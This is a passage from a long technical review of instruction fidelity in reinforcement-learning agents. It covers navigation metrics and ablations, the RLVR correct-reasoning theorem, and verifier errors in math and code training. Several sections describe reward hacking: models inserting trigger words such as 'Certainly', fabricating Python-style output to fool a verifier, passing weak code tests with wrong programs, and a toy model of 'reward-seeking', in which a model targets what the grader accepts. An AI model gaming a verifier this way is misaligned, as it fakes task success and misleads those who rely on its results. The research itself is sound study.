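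Anderson and colleagues told the people writing the instructions that a robot need not follow the exact path as long as it reached the goal. A score based on the end point therefore suited their purpose, but it is a poor measure of whether an agent follows directions. A common refinement, *success weighted by path length* (SPL), multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. SPL penalises wandering, but it gives a full score to an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal, even if the instruction describes a different one.

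### Longer routes and a measure of coverage

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, joined R2R routes so that the described route would no longer coincide with the shortest one. Where one route ended near the start of another, they connected the two and combined their instructions. In the resulting dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), the described routes in the unseen test buildings average 20.2 metres, while the shortest routes between the same points average 10.1.

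They also proposed a measure of instruction fidelity called *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS). Let R be the described route, P the agent's route, and L the length of a route. For each point r on the described route, d(r, P) is the walking distance to the nearest point on the agent's route. With a threshold of 3 metres:

Coverage = average of e^(−d(r, P)/3) over all points r in R

Expected length E = coverage × L(R)

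Length score = E / (E + |E − L(P)|)

CLS = coverage × length score

The length score stops an agent from gaining coverage by wandering through the whole building.

As an example, imagine a corridor around a square block with sides of 6 metres and a viewpoint every 3 metres. The goal is at the next corner, but the instruction sends the agent the long way round, along the other three sides. This route is 18 metres long and has seven viewpoints. If the agent takes the short way instead, those viewpoints are 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres from its route, and its coverage is:

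(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻² + e⁻¹ + 1) / 7 = 0.44

The expected length is 7.9 metres and the agent walked 6, so the length score is 0.81 and the CLS is 0.35. The table compares this route with two others:

| Agent's route | Success | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way to the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Instructed route | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Instructed route, stopping 6 metres early | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

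SPL ranks the agent that ignored the directions above the one that followed them.

### Rewarding the goal or the route

Jain and colleagues then trained two agents with the same network and different rewards. Both agents first learned to imitate demonstrated routes, then trained with a mix of REINFORCE and imitation, with the imitation gradually phased out. The goal-oriented agent earned a reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, plus a reward of 1 for stopping within 3 metres of it. The fidelity-oriented agent earned nothing until the end, when it received 1 for success plus its CLS.

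The table shows results, in per cent, on R4R in unseen buildings. The researchers also tested the agents with only the last five tokens (words or punctuation marks) of the instruction and with no instruction.

| Reward in training | Instruction at test time | Success | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full | 28.6 | 20.4 |
| Goal | Last five tokens | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| Goal | None | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| Fidelity | Full | 26.1 | 34.6 |
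| Fidelity | Last five tokens | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Fidelity | None | 15.5 | 23.0 |

The goal-oriented agent kept two-thirds of its success without any instruction, and its CLS hardly changed. Even with the full instruction, its CLS was slightly below a random walk's 22.3. The fidelity-oriented agent's CLS fell by 11.6 points without the instruction, so its route depended much more on the text.

But the fidelity-oriented agent still led by 5.6 points when neither agent had an instruction, so not all of its advantage came from reading instructions. This was probably because its reward had also taught it to walk a more suitable distance.

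On R2R, the choice of reward made little difference. The goal-oriented agent succeeded 41.1% of the time and the fidelity-oriented agent 40.8%, with CLS scores of 47.4 and 50.9. When the described route is the shortest, rewarding an agent for approaching the goal also rewards it for staying on the route. Both agents used the text, since their success rates fell to 13.0% and 14.3% without it. With only the last five tokens, the rates were 22.2% and 23.2%, which suggests that much of the useful information was about where to stop.

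Two later studies repeated the R4R comparison and found much smaller gaps in CLS. In *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured 33.4 for a goal-oriented agent and 35.4 for an agent with a different fidelity reward. In *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) measured 36.3 and 39.2.

Jain and colleagues' goal-oriented agent walked 32.5 metres on average, well beyond the length of the described routes, while Zhu and colleagues' walked only 12.3 metres and often took shortcuts. Much of the original 14-point gap therefore probably came from the wandering of Jain and colleagues' agent. The fidelity reward did better on this measure in all three studies, but the benefit may be only two or three points.

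### Following the route in order

CLS also doesn't measure the order in which the agent visits the points. Suppose the instruction sends the agent clockwise round the square block and back to its start. An agent that goes anticlockwise instead still covers every viewpoint and walks the right distance, so its CLS is a perfect 1. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score guarantees a perfect match only if the route does not loop.

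Ilharco and colleagues addressed this with *dynamic time warping*, a method from speech processing for comparing two sequences. It matches the points of the two routes in order, allows one point to match several, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance, DTW. The normalised score is:

nDTW = e^(−DTW / (3 × number of points in R))

For the anticlockwise loop, the total distance is 48 metres over nine points, which gives an nDTW of 0.17. The agent that took the short way to the next corner scores 0.24. A stricter version, SDTW, equals nDTW when the agent stops near the goal and zero otherwise.

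Ilharco and colleagues checked nDTW against human judgement by asking nine people to rank sets of five routes by how well a robot had followed a given path. The rankings agreed better with nDTW than with CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still lists both nDTW and SDTW among the field's measures.

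### Transfer to longer instructions

An agent that has learned to carry out directions should also cope with longer ones. Zhu and colleagues tested this by joining three or four R2R routes into new datasets, R6R and R8R. Their instructions average 91 and 122 words, compared with 58 in R4R. The table gives SDTW, in per cent, for agents trained only on R4R and tested in unseen buildings:

| Agent | R2R | R4R | R6R | R8R |
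|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 20.2 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Fidelity reward | 18.3 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| BabyWalk | 27.8 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 11.1 |

The fidelity reward alone improved results slightly on longer instructions and worsened them somewhat on shorter ones. BabyWalk, the researchers' own agent, did far better with the same kind of reward. It splits an instruction into short pieces, learns by imitation to carry out each one, and keeps a summary of the pieces it has completed. It then practises by reinforcement learning, first on the last piece of an instruction, then on the last two, and so on up to the last four.

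With this method, the agent trained on R2R's short, direct routes did almost as well on R8R as the agent trained on R4R's indirect routes, scoring 9.8 compared with 11.1. Indirect training routes may therefore matter less if the agent learns what each part of an instruction means.

Zhu and colleagues also measured BabyWalk after each stage of training. On R4R, imitation alone produced 24.7% success and a CLS of 27.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the fidelity reward barely changed success, at 25.0%, but raised CLS to 45.5. Practising on gradually longer tasks raised success to 27.3% and CLS to 49.4. Some of the first gain in CLS came from less wandering, since the average route shrank from 43.4 to 22.8 metres, but nDTW also rose, from 24.3 to 34.4. In this case, the agent followed its instructions poorly after imitation, and reinforcement learning with a more informative reward helped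 it follow them better.

Imitation learning, like a goal-only reward, can train an agent to reach the goal without following the route. When an agent strays from the route during training, the usual method teaches it the next move on the shortest path to the goal, which may not match the instruction. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) instead taught the agent to head for the nearest waypoint on the described route. In unseen buildings, this raised the success rate from 29% to 35% and nDTW from 0.50 to 0.54.

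### Removing the images or the instruction

We can also find out what an agent relies on by training it without some of its input. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, did this on R2R with agents that learned by imitation. They used two methods. In *teacher forcing*, the agent follows the demonstrated route throughout training. In *student forcing*, it makes its own moves and learns which move would have been best at each point. The table gives success in unseen buildings, in per cent:

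| Input | Teacher forcing | Student forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction only | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Images only | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 17.1 | 3.2 |

When trained with teacher forcing, the agent did better without images. An agent given neither images nor instructions, only its previous action and the available actions, kept most of the success rate. R2R routes are short and have similar shapes, so simple habits work fairly well. A fixed rule of choosing a random direction and taking up to five steps forward succeeded 16.3% of the time.

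With student forcing, both inputs contributed, but an agent that never received an instruction still succeeded about 60% as often as the full agent. In buildings it had seen in training, it succeeded nearly 80% as often.

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) found in *Are You Looking?* that two stronger agents, also trained by imitation, gained little from images in unseen buildings. When each version used the training method that worked better for it, one agent succeeded 35.2% of the time without images and 29.0% with them, while the other succeeded 39.7% of the time without images and 40.5% with them. In familiar buildings, images raised the second agent's success from 36.1% to 62.8%, so it had probably learned what those particular buildings looked like.

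Hu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn left at the couch. If there is only one place to turn left, the agent doesn't need to recognise a couch, so it can ignore that part of the instruction, as described earlier.

The words that agents disregard vary. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) reports a similar pattern on city streets. Hiding the names of objects during training and testing hardly changed the agent's success, but hiding direction words reduced it significantly.

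Success over a whole route is a coarse measure for such tests, because one early mistake can throw off the rest of the route. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) instead led agents to a chosen point, added a short instruction, and recorded how it changed the probabilities of the next move. They studied HAMT, an agent trained with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. Telling it to turn left and walk forward raised the probability of going left by 38 percentage points, but telling it to walk towards a visible object raised the probability of moving in roughly that direction by only 7 points.

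Yang and colleagues also compared HAMT with two agents that had lower overall success. In this comparison, agents with higher success followed instructions better. The average probability of a correct response was 31.1% and 33.5% for the other two agents and 38.5% for HAMT. Most of the gain was in stopping and turning, and all three agents scored between 11% and 13% for objects.

### Two instructions at the same fork

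*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) applied a stricter test to four recent navigation models. These models build on large vision-language models and control the agent with four actions: forward, left, right and stop.

Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of routes in the same building that share a stretch and then fork. Existing annotations link each part of an instruction to a part of the route, so the researchers could cut both instructions at the fork. They kept the part that describes the route already travelled and added either its original ending or the ending from the other route. Both resulting instructions describe routes the agent can take.

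This gave 3,252 test cases. In each one, the model receives the two instructions separately, with the same position, view and history. Only the text about what to do next differs, so the building and the earlier moves can't explain a difference in the model's response.

For each branch, the researchers had a reference sequence of up to four correct actions. They measured how likely the model considered each sequence under each instruction. A model passes a case if both sequences become more likely when the instruction asks for them. For example, it would pass with these probabilities:

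| Instruction | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Go right | 0.30 | 0.60 |

This model still prefers the right-hand branch when told to go left. Passing the test therefore shows that the instruction shifts the probabilities in the correct direction, but the model may still choose the wrong branch.

The success rates below are those that the models' developers reported for unseen buildings in the RxR-CE benchmark. *PRET* (2024) notes that the routes in the benchmark's underlying dataset are longer than R2R's and are not the shortest possible. The last column gives the average relative rise in the probability of a correct action when the instruction asks for it.

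| Model | Reported success | Same actions under both instructions | Cases passed | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.79% | 29.15% | 1% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.49% | 70.60% | 55% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.41% | 80.38% | 131% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.75% | 72.88% | 44% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest reported success but passed only 29.15% of cases, and it usually produced the same actions regardless of the instruction. FutureNav and StreamVLN had almost equal success, but their pass rates differed by nearly ten percentage points.

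Sun and colleagues compare the pass rates with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that each of the two probabilities is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. Their independence is doubtful. If a model chose only between the two branches, raising the probability of one would lower that of the other, and a model that responded at random would pass half the time. The 25% is therefore only a rough guide, but Uni-NaVid's tiny rise in probability also suggests that the instruction had little effect at these forks.

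A change in actions is not by itself good evidence that an agent is following the instruction. In another comparison, the researchers kept the ending of the instruction and the correct actions the same, but changed the route the agent had already taken and its description. FutureNav's actions changed in 72% of these cases, almost as often as when the ending changed (75%). StreamVLN's actions changed less often, in 49% of these cases and in 68% when the ending changed.

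StreamVLN responded more strongly when the two instructions called for opposite turns than when one called for a turn and the other for moving forward. Its response was weaker when the description of the completed route was longer. It also assigned higher probability to the correct actions with original instructions than with recombined ones. This difference was about twice as large for routes from the training data as for routes in unseen buildings, which may mean that the model had partly memorised its training examples.

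The test covers only the first four actions after a fork, so it would miss an agent that took the wrong branch and later corrected itself. Some of the joined instructions may also read unnaturally. Four models with success rates between 51% and 56% are too few to establish how success and instruction following are related in general, but they show that a model can have a competitive success rate while hardly responding to the instruction at a fork.

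NavBind doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused this. In *FutureNav*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained their model to imitate expert routes. The version with the most data also learned from corrections to its own attempts. They describe the other three models as learning a direct mapping from observations to actions, which doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the training method, so their finding is about what the success score measures.

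## Whether training on many tasks removes accidental success

The earlier calculations of how an update can favour a spurious program covered one task at a time. Training averages the updates from many tasks, and the average can favour the instructed behaviour even when most of the single updates do not. Guu and colleagues make this argument in a footnote. If several instructions mention a yellow hat, each has a correct program that contains `hasHat(yellow)`. The spurious programs may instead pick out the man wearing it by his red shirt in one world and by his position in another. Their contributions to the average may therefore cancel out, while those of the correct programs add up.

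How much agreement this takes depends on the weights. In the earlier example, the spurious program started out 100 times as likely as the correct one and received 99% of the update. Suppose the same happens in every world, but the spurious description varies and each one is equally common. `hasHat(yellow)` then gets the largest total update only if there are more than 100 different spurious descriptions. With the smoothed weights (β = 0.25), four are enough. The correct description has a further advantage that these figures leave out, because a program that looks for a red shirt picks the wrong man in most other worlds and loses probability there as the successful programs gain it.

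Training on many tasks doesn't always remove accidental success. The standard model in SCENE trained on thousands of examples and still referred to people only by position. The argument also holds only if accidental successes differ from task to task. In the cheese maze, going to the top right corner worked in all 100,000 training mazes, so it was rewarded as often as going to the cheese.

### A theorem about correct reasoning

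In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for language models. They consider a model that writes out its reasoning and earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The training method is GRPO. It computes a response's advantage by taking the response's reward, subtracting the average reward for a group of responses to the same question, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

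The theorem uses three quantities:

- p is the share of responses with correct reasoning.
- α is the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer.
- β is the probability that flawed reasoning leads to the right answer.

In a large group, the average reward is:

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The average advantages are then:

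Correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

Flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training raises the share of correct reasoning even though the verifier does not check the reasoning.

Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time, and only 20% of responses reason correctly. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is therefore 0.48/0.49 = +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.12/0.49 = −0.24 for flawed reasoning. The table also shows what happens as correct reasoning becomes more common, if α and β stay the same:

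| Share of correct reasoning | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, flawed | Flawed reasoning with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.97 | −0.24 | +1.18 |
| 50% | +0.61 | −0.61 | +0.82 |
| 80% | +0.29 | −1.16 | +0.53 |

### What the average hides

The theorem is limited because a lucky response with flawed reasoning gets the same advantage as a sound response with the right answer, as the last column shows. In the first row, 42 of every 100 responses earn the reward, and training strengthens all of them, including the 24 that contain flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning gets a negative advantage on average only because the other 56 flawed responses give wrong answers and receive −0.85 each.

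The theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one kind of behaviour, but some flawed methods work much better than others. A method that gets the right answer on this question with probability s has an average advantage of (s − μ)/σ. A shortcut that always works here gets +1.18, compared with +0.97 for correct reasoning, because correct reasoning sometimes still ends in a wrong answer.

The theorem's condition holds even in the maze from the introduction. The instructed route a₁ always reaches the star and most other routes miss it, so α is greater than β. But the scrambled route a₃ also reaches the star every time and gets the same advantage as a₁. Only training on other tasks can teach the agent to distinguish a₁ from a₃, however long it trains on that maze.

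How quickly they do so depends on how often the shortcut works elsewhere. Suppose a policy uses one shortcut on many questions, all with the average reward of 0.42 from the first row. Training strengthens the shortcut if it works on more than 42% of them. By the last row, the average reward has risen to 0.78, so the shortcut must work on more than 78% of the questions to be strengthened further. Shortcuts are therefore less likely to last as the policy improves, provided the policy treats the questions alike. If it can recognise the questions where a shortcut works, it can keep using the shortcut there, much as a maze agent can memorise a separate route for each maze.

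Small groups also weaken the theorem. With eight responses per question and the numbers in the first row, about 19% of groups contain at least one lucky response and none that reaches the right answer through sound reasoning. In those groups, only responses with flawed reasoning receive positive advantage.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β. A model can pick up a bias in pretraining that happens to give right answers, and reinforcement learning may then strengthen it. They also apply the proof to length and conclude that training makes responses longer if long responses are right more often than short ones. The proof therefore implies that training favours any feature of a response that goes together with reward, and correct reasoning is only one such feature.

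### Did reasoning improve?

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, with a version trained with RLVR on math problems. As in earlier studies, the original model often caught up when both had many attempts at a problem, but Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's right answers were lucky.

In one competition problem, the corners of a rhombus lie on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The original model's solution treated the rhombus as a square, which was not given, and then placed the crossing point away from the origin. Its final answer, 480, was still correct.

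When Wen and colleagues counted only correct answers with correct reasoning, the trained model outperformed the original model on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems were released after the original model's training data cutoff. The difference was less clear on two other math benchmarks, and on a third, which includes many physics problems, the trained model did no better.

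Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. It checked each response three times, and the researchers reported results for responses that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. They also checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. If the three checks were independent, a judge that approved 10% of flawed solutions on each check would approve only 0.1% of them all three times. But a model that checks the same text three times will probably repeat many of its mistakes, so requiring all three approvals filters out fewer flawed solutions than this calculation implies.

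Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning, which rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. The theorem helps explain why these flaws are hard to remove. When every response to a question has the right answer, they all earn the same reward, so the model can no longer learn anything about its reasoning from that question.

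### Random errors and consistent ones

The same calculation applies when the verifier itself makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, at random. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is then:

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺

This has the same form as α − β, but with right answers in place of correct reasoning. If both error rates are 20%, J falls from 1 to 0.6, which weakens the learning signal but doesn't change its direction.

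Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a math benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training without errors. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4.

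Random errors do not depend on anything the model writes, so it cannot learn to cause them. Consistent errors are different. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two by adding errors to a verifier that was otherwise perfect. They trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model got right on a single attempt:

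| Verifier in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
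| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Consistent false negatives, where the verifier rejects correct answers, mainly delayed learning. The models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected and then improved almost as usual. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

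Consistent false positives did far more damage. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of their responses and otherwise reasoned much as before. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly all of them earned the reward, which left the models little to learn from. Accuracy stopped rising well below what they could have reached. With "python", the models wrote text that looked like Python code and made up its output. One response gave −33.05 as the answer to the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

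#### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether the behaviour that comes with the trigger tends to give right answers. They measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage the response would have received from an error-free verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than other responses to the same question. In these terms, the theorem of Wen and colleagues gives conditions under which correct reasoning has a positive conditional advantage.

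How often the trigger appears before training also matters. Egashira and colleagues tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
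| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding "to the result" led the model to describe its additions in those words, but it still added correctly. Rewarding "reason step by" led it to repeat the wording of the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was half as common at the start. Rewarding it did almost no harm, and the model learned to give right answers without the phrase.

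These runs lasted at most 300 steps, so a rare trigger may just have needed a longer run. In Geodesic's simulations, a policy could learn the honest approach first and still switch to a hack that earned more reward. A model can also fail to produce the trigger at all. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the trained models' accuracy poorly. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers to accept only approximations above the right answer, or only those below it. This removed about half of the false positives, but the trained models were less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed their answers in one direction.

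Each full run in these experiments used 32,000 sums without repeating any. This variety did not help against "Certainly" or "python", because both words earned the reward on every sum. Occasional checks by the perfect verifier did help. Using it in one step out of ten prevented most of the harm in the plateau cases, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

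### Weak and strong tests for code

A word that earns the reward on every question is an extreme case. Verifiers for code usually make mistakes that vary more from task to task. They run a program on only a few tests, so they accept certain wrong programs on certain tasks, and they accept the same ones every time. These are false positives, but like spurious routes, each one works only on its own task.

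Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much harm weak tests do and registered the main hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model for code, and 250 tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version of the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

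Zhang reports that 8.82% of the attempts rewarded by the weak tests failed the larger test set, although the share is about 15% to 18% according to other figures in the same paper. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded cases and found that 47.57% were truly wrong code, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for reasons such as time limits or faulty tests in the larger set. Truly wrong code therefore earned roughly 4% to 8% of the rewards.

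Zhang then tested both versions on 292 new tasks, using the larger sets of tests. The version trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless result. During training, however, the version with weak tests had earned 8.37 points more reward.

#### Selection of existing mistakes

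Training on the weak tests does not seem to have taught the model new mistakes. The share of false positives was about as high in the first steps as later on. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted quite well which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the task that kept producing the most wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one of them.

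Training still often reinforced wrong code. In 11.9% of the groups of eight attempts with at least one reward, every rewarded program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the strong tests. In groups with both false positives and correct programs, the two kinds earned the same reward, so the comparison did not favor the correct ones.

Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed similar patterns in training. Zhang also ran both for 800 steps and found no increase in the share of groups in which only false positives earned reward. The evidence is weak for the Llama model, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

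The results are less clear for new tasks of the kind where weak tests let wrong programs through. After training on weak tests, the first model scored 1.60 points lower on these tasks, while the DeepSeek model scored 1.39 points higher. Zhang treats both figures as exploratory.

The overall gap was small, but neither version learned much either. Training raised the first model's score by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of a gain of that size. The strong tests also had faults, so the experiment compared two imperfect rewards and may understate what a perfect one would achieve.

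### Why the maze agents lost so much more

Spurious routes cost the maze agents 22.8 points, and wrong programs cost Zhang's model almost nothing that the experiment could detect. The number of tasks cannot explain this, since there were 240 training mazes and 250 programming tasks. The experiments differ in several other ways:

| Experiment | Model at the start | Rewarded behaviour that missed the aim | Effect on new tasks |
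|---|---|---|---|
| Text maze | Untrained | Different routes in each maze, all kept in memory | Large loss |
| Sums with a trigger word | Pretrained, 1.7 and 7 billion parameters | The same word on every sum | Plateau or collapse |
| Weak code tests | Pretrained, 1.5 billion parameters | Different wrong programs, mostly on a minority of tasks | Little or none |

Pretraining is probably a large part of the explanation. The maze agents started without knowing what "Left" or "Up" meant and could learn this only from rewards, so rewarding a spurious route interfered with learning those meanings. Zhang's model could already read a programming task and write a reasonable program for it, so its earlier training could counteract the effect of a reward for a wrong program.

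The amount of spurious success also matters. A maze agent's memory may have held as many as nine spurious routes for each instructed one, and the agent practised the same routes for thousands of passes. Zhang's model, by contrast, wrote new programs at every step, and more than four out of five rewarded attempts passed the strong tests.

Pretraining does not protect a model when the same wrong behaviour is rewarded on every task, as with the trigger words. Egashira and colleagues saw the same plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining also does not fully protect a model when the errors differ from task to task but are very common. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment that replaced every reference answer with a wrong answer from a model, so training consistently rewarded a particular wrong answer to each question. This lowered the score on a math benchmark by 9 points.

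No experiment has varied pretraining, the share of spurious successes and the length of training one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Zhang's result also covers only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so it may not apply to larger ones. A larger model may write fewer wrong programs at the start of training, but it may also be better at finding what the tests fail to check.

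### Does variety favour strategies that work everywhere?

The agreement argument relies on progress in one task carrying over to others. The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It divides a language model's attempts into those where the model uses a skill specific to the task and those where it reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that, which the essay calls *reward-seeking*. Both approaches can eventually earn the full reward, and each improves faster the more the model uses it.

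On a single task, training can favor the specific skill over the general strategy if the model learns the skill quickly. Adding tasks shifts training toward the general strategy if that strategy transfers better. For example, suppose that one unit of progress with the general strategy on a task adds a tenth of a unit on every other task. With 101 tasks, the general strategy gains 11 units per task in each round of training, while a skill that does not transfer gains one.

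In the toy model, reward-seeking therefore wins once there are enough different tasks, provided that it starts with an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes.

The same reasoning supports Guu and colleagues' optimism about the maze, since training on more mazes should favour reading the text, which transfers to new mazes, over memorising routes, which doesn't. But variety favours every strategy that transfers, including ones the designer didn't want. A model that works out what each verifier will accept can do well on a thousand different tasks without trying to follow the instruction in any of them. In the comments on the essay, its author notes that such a model might behave very badly or perfectly well in new conditions, depending on what it expects the grader to reward.

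A reader pointed out that transfer cannot define reward-seeking, because arithmetic also transfers well. Training on more tasks can therefore remove shortcuts that work on only some tasks, but it can favor one general strategy over another only if the two earn different rewards on some of those tasks.

The toy model makes the strong assumptions that every attempt is of one kind or the other and that getting better at the task itself does not help a reward-seeking attempt. The essay calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models whose skills and transfer researchers can measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to make such measurements. It introduces a formal framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common, and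 reports tests of it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

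## Learning a second reward that discounts accidental success

Agarwal and colleagues changed the reward rather than adding more training tasks. Their method, *Meta Reward Learning* (MeRL), learns an *auxiliary reward* that ranks successful trajectories against one another. An auxiliary reward counts as good if a policy trained on it succeeds on tasks outside the training set, so nobody has to label the successes as purposeful or accidental.

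### One round of MeRL

MeRL uses a training set and a separate *validation set*, with a memory of successful trajectories for each. One round has five steps:

1. The policy attempts tasks from both sets, and its successes go into the two memories.
2. The auxiliary reward scores each stored training success.
3. The policy takes one gradient step towards the training successes with high scores.
4. The algorithm measures how much probability the updated policy gives to the stored validation successes.
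5. The algorithm adjusts the auxiliary reward in the direction that would have made this validation result better.

The score is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the whole trajectory and how it relates to the instruction. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the features and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are their weights, the auxiliary reward is:

R_φ(a | x) = R(a | x) × (φ₁f₁(a, x) + φ₂f₂(a, x) + …)

The original reward R is 0 for a failure, so a failed attempt earns nothing whatever its features. With θ for the policy's parameters, the third step is:

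θ′ = θ + α ∇O_train, where O_train = Σ R_φ(a | x) π_θ(a | x) + entropy bonus

The sum covers the stored training successes, and α is the step size. The validation objective uses the original reward and the updated policy:

O_val = Σ R(a | x) π_θ′(a | x), summed over the stored validation successes

The weights φ do not appear in O_val, but they influenced θ′, so the chain rule gives their effect:

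∇_φ O_val = (effect of θ′ on O_val) × (effect of φ on θ′)

The weights then move a small step, of size γ, in this direction.

### A small example

Suppose an agent either follows the text or takes a detour, and a single parameter θ sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) that it follows the text in any maze. In the training maze, both routes reach the goal. In the validation maze, a trap blocks the detour. One feature marks routes that follow the text and another marks detours. Both features' weights start at 1, θ starts at 0, and there is no entropy bonus.

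The training objective is pφ₁ + (1 − p)φ₂, and its gradient is p(1 − p)(φ₁ − φ₂). The weights are equal, so the gradient is zero and p stays at 0.5. Under the original reward, p would remain there because both habits always earn 1.

MeRL also calculates how a different φ₁ would have changed success in the validation maze. With α = 1, raising φ₁ by a small δ would have raised θ′ by 0.25δ, and the probability of success by 0.25 × 0.25δ = 0.0625δ. Raising φ₂ by δ would have lowered that probability by the same amount. With γ = 4, the new weights are therefore 1.25 and 0.75. In the next round, the training gradient is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.531. The policy has begun to favour the text, even though both habits still succeed in the training maze.

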